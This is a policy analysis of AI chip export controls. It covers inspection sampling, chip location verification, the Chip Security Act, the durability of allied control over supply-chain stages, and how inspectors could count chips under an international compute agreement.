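If 5% of a site's chips are missing, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, the same chance requires 299 checks. These numbers are almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000.

Sampling works less well when a few buyers divert everything they receive. If 2 of 200 buyers do this and inspectors visit 60 at random, the inspectors have only a 51% chance of visiting at least one of the two. A registry helps because it lets inspectors concentrate on buyers with unusual records, such as a new company with a very large order.

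### Location from the speed of light

A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature, which shows that this chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

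$$\frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t\ \text{km}$$

A 10 ms round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km. For a server in Singapore, the bounds are as follows.

| Round trip | Greatest distance | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | The chip is in or very near Singapore |
| 2 ms | 200 km | It is in the surrounding region |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | It is not in mainland China |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | It could be as far away as Hainan, in southern China |

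The test can show that a chip is close, but not that it is far away. Cables take detours, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to sign its reply, so even a nearby chip can reply slowly. The verifier therefore needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be, and should use the fastest of several replies. If several servers test the chip, it must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

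Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. Location checks also don't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a chip remotely while it stays where its owner said it would be. The November rule on remote access covers this kind of use, which location checks can't detect.

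The method also depends on keeping the key secret. If someone extracts it, a correct signature no longer proves that the chip sent the reply. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem. Ansari argues that governance hardware should reliably show signs of tampering but doesn't have to be tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same standard when it verifies nuclear sites.

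### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software that tracks the location of its chips. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it as an optional update that Nvidia had shown privately but not released. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the product, Fleet Intelligence, is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

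On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that buy AI chips to rent them out) outside the United States. It will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. But Nvidia gave no start date or list of chips, and didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. The 100,000 chips are less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. Voltgrid News says the signed reports work only on Blackwell and newer chips, which excludes the H100 and H200.

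Nvidia has strong leverage over its customers while chips are scarce. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to name their customers before it allocates chips to them, and that it can take chips back if a data centre is late. A company that wants chips next year has good reason to comply. Nvidia has less leverage over a front company that plans to buy only once, and a glut would weaken its leverage over everyone.

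The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could choose location signals or settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text doesn't require audits to be random or unannounced, and that a one-year delay is too long. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but both points are sound. The sampling formula above works only if inspectors choose the chips at random and the owner can't prepare. If a quarter of Nvidia's chips go to buyers outside the United States, about 1.5 million would ship to them during the delay at the 2026 rate.

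The act was not law as of 5 December 2026. It is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want in the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the sponsors needed. Congress had not released the final text, so the March wording may change.

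### Where tracking should start

The March text applies once a chip is exported or changes hands abroad. Fleet Intelligence starts later, once a customer has installed the chip and switched it on. Before then, the chip may have passed through a server maker and one or more distributors, and it could go missing at any of them.

The best place to start tracking chips is at packaging and final test. Before packaging, there are only separate dies and memory stacks to register, and some of them will fail. At final test, the manufacturer knows which packages work and can record a serial number and a matching key for each. Few sites do this work, and BIS already approves packaging companies under its foundry rule. Koopmanschap and Barten would start earlier, following each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation.

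The registry would need to list every chip individually. If an auditor instead estimated Nvidia's output from the number of dies that went into packaging, an error of one percentage point in the assumed yield would change the result by about 59,000 chips, roughly as many as the low estimate for all three smuggling cases. The registry should therefore also record failed packages and confirm that they were destroyed.

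Registration at final test would also make missing chips easier to notice. If a chip hasn't come online within, say, six months, an inspector can ask where it is. Many delays will have innocent explanations, since data centres often open late and licensed chips can get stuck on the way, as the H200s in Hong Kong did.

### Recording the memory as well

Manufacturers could register HBM stacks too. Three companies make nearly all of them, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite as one reason monitoring production is feasible. Each stack would get a serial number at the memory plant, and the packager would record which stacks went into which chip. A stack can't respond to a location signal because it has no network connection, but once it is inside a registered chip, tracking the chip also tracks the memory.

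The main benefit would be finding HBM stacks that never reach a registered chip, including any that reach China separately. BIS requires a small version of this system, a stack count with a 1% tolerance, under one exception to its HBM ban.

That 1% tolerance would be too loose for the whole industry. The world makes perhaps 90 million HBM stacks a year, so 1% is 900,000. At four stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 80%, that would be enough for 180,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, three-quarters of the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026. An HBM registry would have to match individual serial numbers, which is more work than counting, but companies that already test every stack could easily do it.

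### Objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing. Independent experts had already told Reuters that much of the technology was built into Nvidia's chips. Fleet Intelligence shows that software can report location on a large scale, but not that it would withstand a determined government.

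Any added function can also create a security weakness. This is a serious objection to Foster's other idea, disabling unlicensed chips, because a mistake or a stolen credential could shut down a lawful data centre. Congress can require a location check without requiring an off switch. The check carries much less risk because the chip only responds to a query and doesn't execute a shutdown command.

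Foreign customers may not want a product that reports to the American government. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the fear that tracking will drive them away from American technology, which would defeat the administration's aim of making other countries rely on it. But the location test reveals only an approximate position, and buyers have few alternatives while Huawei can't meet demand even in China. Tracking can also help customers get a licence. A sales executive with clients in Malaysia told Martin that the new compliance rules were a hurdle, but that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Three companies that make tracking technology also predict faster approvals and more sales, though they would profit from the law.

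Chinese officials suspect that tracking features are backdoors. According to Parameter, they have warned Nvidia about adding vulnerabilities and blocked purchases of its hardware after security reviews. Tracking would give Beijing another reason to refuse licensed chips. This doesn't matter for chips that China isn't allowed to buy, because they have no lawful Chinese customers. If Washington wants Chinese developers to stay on Nvidia's software, it could exempt licensed sales from location signals and rely on inspections, provided Beijing allowed them.

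### What tracking can't reach

Tracking covers only chips from allied suppliers. China has no reason to register Huawei's chips with the United States, except perhaps under a treaty. As Huawei makes more chips, smuggled ones will matter less. Suppose smugglers would otherwise bring in 100,000 chips a year, each equal to an H100, and tracking stops all of them. The last column adds these chips to Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output and leaves out licensed imports and rented chips.

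| Year | Huawei's output, H100e | Share of the combined total that tracking removes |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 | 10% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | 9% |
| 2030 scenario | 12–18 million | under 1% |

Smuggling could also grow, and newer chips are more powerful, so 100,000 B300s would equal about 250,000 H100e. But on these figures, tracking is most useful in the next two or three years. If Congress passes the act this month and the Commerce Department takes the full year, the requirement would not begin until December 2027.

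## How long allied control of each stage will last

A control on any stage of China's AI chip production loses its effect once China can supply that stage itself. China can already largely supply its own packaging, but Chinese firms may need another decade to build EUV lithography machines in volume. How long the allies will control each stage affects which controls are worth adding now and which ones they could give up in trade talks without losing much.

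### Ranking the stages

For this ranking, the allies hold a stage until Chinese suppliers can meet most of the needs of China's AI industry at that stage, without allied goods and without a large loss of quality. Four kinds of evidence help to estimate when that will be:

- China's current share of supply, although a large share of older products may mean little for the newest ones
- how many years or product generations Chinese suppliers are behind
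- whether the stage depends on another one that the allies control, in which case it will usually last at least as long as that one
- how easily Chinese buyers can stockpile the product, which delays a control's effect and uses up part of its lifetime.

Table entries in italics are judgements, and the rest come from published figures and reports. The last column counts years from the end of 2026.

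| Stage | Chinese supply now | Chinese lag | Depends on | Stockpiling | Years the allies will probably hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | One laboratory prototype | 10–15 years (ASML, 2024) | Allied optics and other parts | *Hardly possible* | *7–12* |
| Leading-edge logic (3 nm and better) | None | Half of TSMC's density through 2030 | EUV machines | *Hard since the 2025 foundry rule* | *5–14* |
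| Other advanced fab tools | 35% of the home market, mostly for older chips | *Varies widely by tool* | Imported parts | Easy | *4–8* |
| Finished AI chips | About half of the home market | 3–4 years | Every other stage | Easy | *4–7* |
| DUV immersion machines | On trial in 2025 | *Several years* | Imported parts | Easy | *3–6* |
| HBM | Limited production starting | Two generations | Fab tools, and EUV after HBM4 | Easy | *2–4* |
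| Advanced packaging | Enough for Huawei's present output | 80% yield, against 98% at TSMC | *Few controlled tools* | Easy | *0–4* |

ASML estimates that China will first build machines that match ASML's best between 2034 and 2039. The range for EUV starts a year earlier because China could begin with a less capable machine. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, says former ASML engineers reportedly built the Shenzhen prototype with parts from older ASML machines. That prototype doesn't show that Chinese firms can make the parts themselves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature, which also favours a long estimate.

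Allied control of leading-edge logic would normally last longer than control of EUV, since a fab needs time to learn to use the machines. The upper end of the range for logic allows two years for this learning. The lower end is 2031, Huawei's optimistic target date for matching a 1.4 nm process with stacked logic.

The 35% share for other tools overstates China's position in AI chips. Chinese firms supply 40% of the country's market for etching and deposition tools, but far less of the advanced tools it needs. DUV immersion ranks lower because a Chinese machine is already on trial and doesn't need to match ASML's newest model.

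The figure for finished chips is TrendForce's projection for 2026, as cited by Shivakumar and colleagues. Epoch AI expects Huawei to first come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200 with the Ascend 970, four years after the B200 arrived. Matching Nvidia in volume will take longer. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes two to four times as much compute as China might have bought from Nvidia in 2026 at Nvidia's old share of sales. Chinese demand will have grown by then, so 2030 is about the earliest that domestic chips could meet most of it.

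The HBM range covers memory for the chips Huawei makes now. Allies should keep control of generations after HBM4 for about as long as they control EUV. In packaging, the estimate is zero years for placing dies side by side and four years for the bonders that place large, tested dies on a wafer.

All these ranges would be narrower if outsiders knew more about Chinese progress. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, points out that American toolmakers learned less about it after the 2022 rules made them withdraw staff from Chinese fabs.

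### Speed against durability

The controls that last longest are mostly those furthest up the supply chain, but they also take the longest to have an effect. The HBM ban works faster than the tool controls, but China may escape it within four years. The ban on finished chips works fastest, and it outlasts the HBM ban only because Huawei can't make up for it without replacing every other stage of the supply chain. If the allies dropped their controls on tools and memory, the ban on finished chips would lose its effect much sooner.

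Suppose a memory control and a tool control would each deprive China of 1 million H100e a year while they worked. The memory control takes one year to start working and then lasts three years. The tool control takes four years to start working and then lasts eight.

| | Memory control | Tool control |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which China loses compute | 2–4 | 5–12 |
| Loss in the first five years | 3 million | 1 million |
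| Total loss | 3 million | 8 million |
| Total if each year counts 20% less than the year before | 2.0 million | 1.7 million |

The tool control hurts China more in total, but the memory control has the larger effect if each year counts at least 18% less than the one before. Someone might discount the future that steeply if they expect the next few years to decide which country leads in AI, but not if they expect a long competition.

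The allies can impose both controls together, which would reduce China's compute in every year from the second to the twelfth. It would be a mistake to wait until the memory control had faded before imposing the tool control. A tool control begun at the start of year 5 would not take effect until year 9, so China would have four years without losses. If Chinese toolmakers still caught up at the end of year 12, the tool control would deny China only 4 million H100e instead of 8 million.

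An early ban might also make Chinese toolmakers catch up sooner. In this example, the ban would be worse than waiting only if it brought their success forward by more than four years.

### Do controls speed up China's replacement of imports?

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that broad American controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools. In what they call "design-out," Chinese fabs plan their production lines around Chinese, Japanese or European machines because they no longer trust American suppliers. The lost sales leave American toolmakers with less money for research. Reinsch and colleagues want Washington to limit further unilateral controls and offer allies incentives to act jointly. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two toolmakers that lose sales under the controls, paid for the study,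 which is a reason to treat it with caution but not to dismiss it.

The best evidence for this view is that Chinese chipmakers bought more Chinese tools once they feared losing foreign supply. Shivakumar and colleagues estimate that China had put about $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014, but its chipmakers were still reluctant to buy Chinese tools. Those tools had 10–15% of the home market before the controls tightened, and their share then rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025.

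CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, disputes how much of this the controls caused. Allen dates the start of the modern controls to April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. China's 2015 industrial roadmap had already called for Chinese firms to supply half the equipment for 90–32 nm chips before 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm chips before 2025. It also called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. A 2006 plan had also sought self-sufficiency.

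Allen also points to solar cells and electric vehicles, where Chinese firms advanced quickly without American export controls and sometimes with foreign help. In chipmaking, research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. The later rules deprived these firms of American parts and advice, which may have offset the benefit of having more customers.

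Sales figures don't show American toolmakers losing the Chinese market either. Every year from 2016 to 2024, sales by the three largest grew faster in China than in the rest of the world. Much of that growth was probably stockpiling. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said their Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought. These figures don't refute Reinsch and colleagues' argument, since American firms could still have sold less than they would have without the controls. Toolmakers have told CSIS that this happened, but they have an interest in saying so.

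The jump in Chinese toolmakers' market share is also weaker evidence than it looks. If fabs had bought the same amount from Chinese firms in 2025 as in 2024 but cut imports by 38% after stockpiling, the share would have risen from 25% to 35%. Imports probably didn't fall that far, but a smaller fall could explain part of the rise. Shivakumar and colleagues add that China beat its 30% target. They may mean the target in the 2015 roadmap, but that target covered equipment for 20–14 nm chips, and they accept that the recent gains were probably in equipment for older chips.

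One of Allen's own examples supports his opponents. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC began a campaign, involving more than 800 people, to remove American technology from its supply chain. China already wanted to replace American technology, but the United States' treatment of ZTE seems to have made this urgent for YMTC, even though no significant American controls applied to the company at the time.

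Several kinds of evidence could help settle the dispute:

- **Controlled and uncontrolled tools of similar difficulty.** If controls speed up replacement, Chinese firms should gain share faster in the controlled kinds after each rule takes effect. Allen finds the fastest Chinese progress in sectors without controls, but those sectors are also easier.
- **Who replaces the American supplier.** If Japanese and Dutch firms take most of the lost sales, the problem is a lack of allied coordination. If Chinese firms take them, it is faster indigenisation.
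- **Tools in use on 7 nm production lines.** Sales figures mix these with simpler tools for older chips. The share of working wafers that pass through Chinese machines would be a better measure.
- **Research spending and output before and after each rule.** The controls should show up as a break from the earlier trend, after allowing for subsidies and stockpiling.

Relaxing a control is a poor test of whether controls caused China's distrust of imports. Beijing limited purchases of the H200 after Washington allowed them, which fits Allen's view that no American policy would now persuade China to depend on imports. But it fits the opposite view equally well, because the earlier controls could have caused the distrust.

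Controls have probably sped up replacement where Chinese firms could already make a usable product but lacked customers, as with many tools for older chips. They have probably done much less where the obstacle is technical, as with EUV. They seem unlikely to have sped up replacement of the hardest tools by more than four years, so delaying controls on those tools would be a mistake. Allen's criticism of half measures is also persuasive, because an announced but leaky control alarms Chinese buyers almost as much as a strict one while still letting them stockpile.

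### Chinese minerals and the truce

China can retaliate against the allies for keeping control of a stage. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also produces nearly all the world's gallium.

In 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, with few exceptions. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into magnets for electric cars and missiles. That October it announced controls on five more. It also announced controls on products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, copying the American foreign direct product rule.

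Washington issued its Affiliates Rule in September 2025, extending restrictions on Entity List companies to their affiliates. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, each side suspended some of its measures for a year. They have since extended the truce by only two months.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| China's controls of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
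| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling goods with military uses to the US military | In force |
| The US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The dates come from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the military ban remains. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they did not resolve the disputes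 over AI chips and export controls.

The United States made a significant concession for this truce. Huawei's unlisted affiliates can still buy tools that its listed fabs can't, and the Affiliates Rule would have closed much of that gap. But the truce hasn't stopped all new controls. BIS introduced its rule on remote access to AI chips on the same day as the Shenzhen meeting.

China's controls would also do damage sooner. A factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks or months, while a ban on fab tools takes years to reduce China's chip output. If Congress passed the MATCH Act this month, the allies would have until about May 2027 to adopt matching controls under the original 150-day deadline, or until August under the 240 days in the June text. China could let its own suspensions lapse in January. American officials would then face shortages long before their new controls had any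 effect, and would be under pressure to trade those controls away.

China's control of minerals will weaken too. Akimitsu gives rare-earth processing a concentration score of 8,100, the same as TSMC's packaging. But for every mineral with published reserves, he finds deposits less concentrated than refining, so other countries could reduce their dependence by building refineries. Triolo expects the mineral controls to constrain American policy for a decade. That seems near the upper end of the likely range, since refining is much easier to copy than EUV lithography. New plants still take years to build, though, and need protection from cheap Chinese supply. Until they exist, stockpiles of the most critical metals would make American tool controls easier to sustain.

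### New sites and divided allies

American toolmakers have moved much of their production for China abroad. According to Allen, their sales in China were 1.1 times American exports of chipmaking machinery to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. If other firms exported little, the share of those sales shipped from the United States fell from about 90% to a third. Applied Materials and KLA have committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam Research has built its largest factory in Malaysia. Toolmakers originally moved production partly to avoid controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. Chinese customers have also begun asking suppliers to ship from elsewhere and to keep American citizens out of their supply chains.

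The foreign direct product rule can still reach these factories, so the move doesn't end American control, but it makes enforcement depend more on Singapore and Malaysia, which have less reason than the United States to hold China back. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to both countries, and to Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. BIS cited the risk of diversion, and treating these countries as smuggling risks may make their governments less willing to help enforce the tool controls.

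The Netherlands matters more than either, because ASML has no rival in EUV. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) quotes the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". His priority is to get the MATCH Act removed from the American defence bill. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites POLITICO. German support is especially important because two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

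None of these governments proposed selling EUV machines to China, and the EU's trade commissioner offered closer coordination with Washington on equal terms. They disagree with Washington about who decides on new controls. Still, an ally could end allied control of a stage immediately by resuming sales, whereas Chinese engineers need years to develop substitutes.

If there is a constant chance each year that a government whose cooperation is essential drops out, the controls that have to last longest are the most likely to lose that cooperation while they are still needed.

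| Chance each year that an ally drops out | Control survives 3 years | Control survives 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% |

An HBM ban that needs to last three more years can probably survive some resentment among the allies. A ban on EUV machines may need to last ten, so Dutch goodwill matters more than a somewhat stricter rule on older machines. If, to use invented figures, the MATCH Act raised the yearly risk of the EUV ban failing from 5% to 10%, the chance of keeping the machines out of China for a decade would fall from 60% to 35%. A negotiated Dutch ban on servicing would avoid much of that risk, even if it took longer to agree.

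## What to monitor under an international compute agreement

An embargo on China works best at a stage that China can't supply itself. An international agreement to limit AI computing, with China as a member, needs to monitor a stage that every AI chip must pass through. Ideally that stage has few sites, activity that outsiders can see and output that inspectors can count. China's ability to supply the stage itself matters much less under an agreement, because China would have agreed to let inspectors into its plants.

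The best supply stage to embargo can differ from the best one to inspect. EUV machines are the strongest target for an embargo, but SMIC has none, so inspectors who tracked only EUV machines would miss every Huawei chip with SMIC dies. Advanced packaging is a weak target for an embargo because China already does enough of it, but it is much more useful to inspectors because dies and memory go in and a single finished chip comes out.

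Inspectors can count HBM stacks as well in a glut as in a shortage, so scarcity helps them only indirectly. A scarce stage often has few sites, and its owners already keep close track of output that customers are waiting for. A shortage of chips also makes lawful access to them a better reward for joining the agreement.

The United States and China are a long way from such an agreement, and neither of the following commitments requires anyone to count chips. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

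### Where the inspectors would go

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than it took to train some leading models in 2025. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared site that inspectors can enter.

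Inspectors would start monitoring new chips at the fabs and follow HBM and logic dies through testing, packaging and server assembly until the finished chips reached declared sites. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues also propose monitoring key inputs such as EUV machines. They expect little disruption to other industries because AI chips have large amounts of HBM and specialised arithmetic circuits, which inspectors can use to distinguish them from phone chips.

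Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with seven other proposals. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding chips that nobody declared. For new chips, they combine three measures:

- tracking each chip from fabrication to installation
- presuming against any transfer of chips to places outside the agreement
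- halting production at fabs that inspectors can't track, and presuming against sales of fab tools to places outside the agreement.

By one count, six of the eight proposals include production tracking, but only three include fab inspections and only two include export controls on fab tools. The lack of inspections is a serious gap, because without them the production records depend on the fab's honesty.

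Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking and transfer controls to keep working no matter how few chips a violation requires, because inspectors follow each chip individually. Fab controls would weaken as that number fell. A hidden fab would now have to be very large and complex to make enough good chips to matter, but a smaller one would be enough if a dangerous model needed fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, matching a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 chips in five years.

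The draft's limit of 16 H100s is already very low compared with what a fab makes. At the yields assumed earlier for SMIC, two wafers hold about 100 good Ascend 950 dies, enough for 37 working chips, or about 19 H100-equivalents. SMIC may start 20,000 such wafers a month.

### Following chips or finding data centres

Inspectors could instead look for the data centres where companies use the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow the chips, mainly because a government could spread a large training run across many small sites. It might put 5,000 H100s at each of 20 sites instead of 100,000 at one. A government determined to break the rules would probably pay 30% more to do this. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, so its power use wouldn't stand out.

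Evidence from satellite detection supports this preference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs an unusually large cooling plant for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared chips would fail before fab controls did, because a hidden fab would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

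Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' power went to uses other than AI. Data centre inspectors would therefore visit many sites with no AI chips, and some of those sites would hold government secrets. By comparison, fewer than 20 fabs made cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres. For production, they propose a register of key plants, records of every transfer of components, and cameras and inspectors inside fabs. They think fab inspections could begin within a year if governments wanted them.

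### Comparing the stages

The table combines the counts of sites and firms given so far with judgements about how each stage would work for inspectors.

| Stage | Sites | Ease of hiding | Other products affected | Secrets exposed | What inspectors can check the count against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | One EUV maker, a few immersion makers | Very hard for EUV, easier for machines China already owns | Nearly all modern chips | Fab layouts and tool settings | Sales and service records, which show capacity but not output |
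| Logic fabrication | Fewer than 20 fabs | Hard | Phone and computer chips | Yields and chip designs | Dies that packagers receive |
| HBM | Three large makers, plus CXMT and XMC | Hard for a memory fab, easier for a stacking line | Ordinary memory, unless inspectors watch only stacking | Stacking methods and yields | Stacks that packagers receive |
| Packaging and final test | Dozens | Easier than a fab | Some other large processors | Customers and volumes | Dies and stacks going in, chips coming out |
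| Server assembly | Many | Easy | Ordinary servers | Customers and volumes | Chips received and installed |

Packaging and final test is the best single place to count chips, as it is for catching smugglers. But smugglers don't usually own packaging plants, whereas a government could build a secret one. Inspectors who watched only the declared plants wouldn't know how many chips a secret plant was making. Counting logic dies would give them an upper limit, because the plant can't make more chips than it has dies for.

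For HBM, the stacking line is a better place to watch than the memory fab. CXMT should be starting about 320,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month by the end of 2026. If 1% of them were secretly used for HBM, they would produce about 58,000 stacks a month at CXMT's estimated yields, enough for 14,000 Ascend 950DTs before packaging losses. That 1% would be hard to notice in a huge memory fab, but stacking the HBM would require separate machines.

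Lithography machines are the worst place to count AI chips, because the same machine can switch between printing AI chips and phone chips. Registering the machines would still help detect hidden fabs. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes starting with a register of critical chipmaking components, which manufacturers would have to declare to an international body.

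Trade secrets are a problem at every stage. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence affairs website, argues that each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while efforts to limit the exposure leave doubts. For example, inspectors need chip yields to know how many chips a fab could be hiding, but Washington could also use SMIC's yields to see how well its export controls were working. Limited access has some precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving missile plants, but couldn't enter the plants. That wouldn't be enough for chips, which are small and hard to identify from the outside.

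Most of the world's AI logic dies come from Taiwan, which Beijing would not accept as an ordinary party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### How many chips could a country hide?

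Inspectors could compare counts at different stages of the supply chain, much as nuclear inspectors compare the material entering and leaving a plant. As an invented example, suppose a country declares 1 million finished AI chips a year, each with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Those chips would contain 2 million logic dies and 8 million HBM stacks.

| Step | Calculation | Declared amount |
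|---|---|---|
| Logic dies made | 62,500 wafers × 80 | 5 million |
| Good logic dies | × 50% | 2.5 million |
| HBM stacks assembled | | 12.5 million |
| Good stacks | × 80% | 10 million |
| Packages started | 2.5 million ÷ 2, or 10 million ÷ 8 | 1.25 million |
| Finished chips | × 80% | 1 million |

These numbers agree with each other, but that doesn't prove they are true. The country could understate its yields and keep the difference. It could report working chips as failures at the packaging plant. It could also keep back good dies and stacks, then package them in secret. If inspectors know each yield only to within ε, the number of chips it could hide in a year is

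$$\text{hidden chips} = \varepsilon P + y\,\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon L}{2},\ \frac{\varepsilon M}{8}\right)$$

where P is the number of packages started, L is the number of logic dies made, M is the number of stacks assembled, and y is the yield of the secret packaging plant, here also 80%. With an uncertainty of two percentage points, the country could hide 25,000 finished chips at the declared plant. It could also hold back enough dies for 50,000 more and enough stacks for 31,250 more. The stacks are the limit, and after packaging losses they would give another 25,000 chips. The total is 50,000, or 5% of declared output.

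How much hidden chips matter depends on the treaty's limit on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit they propose, 10²⁴ operations. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations. The table assumes that each hidden chip is equivalent to an H100 and runs as efficiently as in Scher and colleagues' calculation.

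| Uncertainty in each yield | Chips hidden in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 5,000 | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 11 hours | 1.3 years |
| 2 points | 50,000 | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 5 points | 125,000 | 2 hours | 3 months |

An estimate accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point might be enough to enforce the higher limit for a few years, though hidden chips would accumulate, but it would be useless for the lower limit. Inspectors can't easily improve the estimate by testing samples. To measure a 50% yield to within two points with 95% confidence, they would have to test about 2,400 dies, or 30 wafers. Measuring it to within 0.2 points would take 3,000 wafers, about 5% of the year's output. They would have to test even more if defects came in clusters, as they often do.

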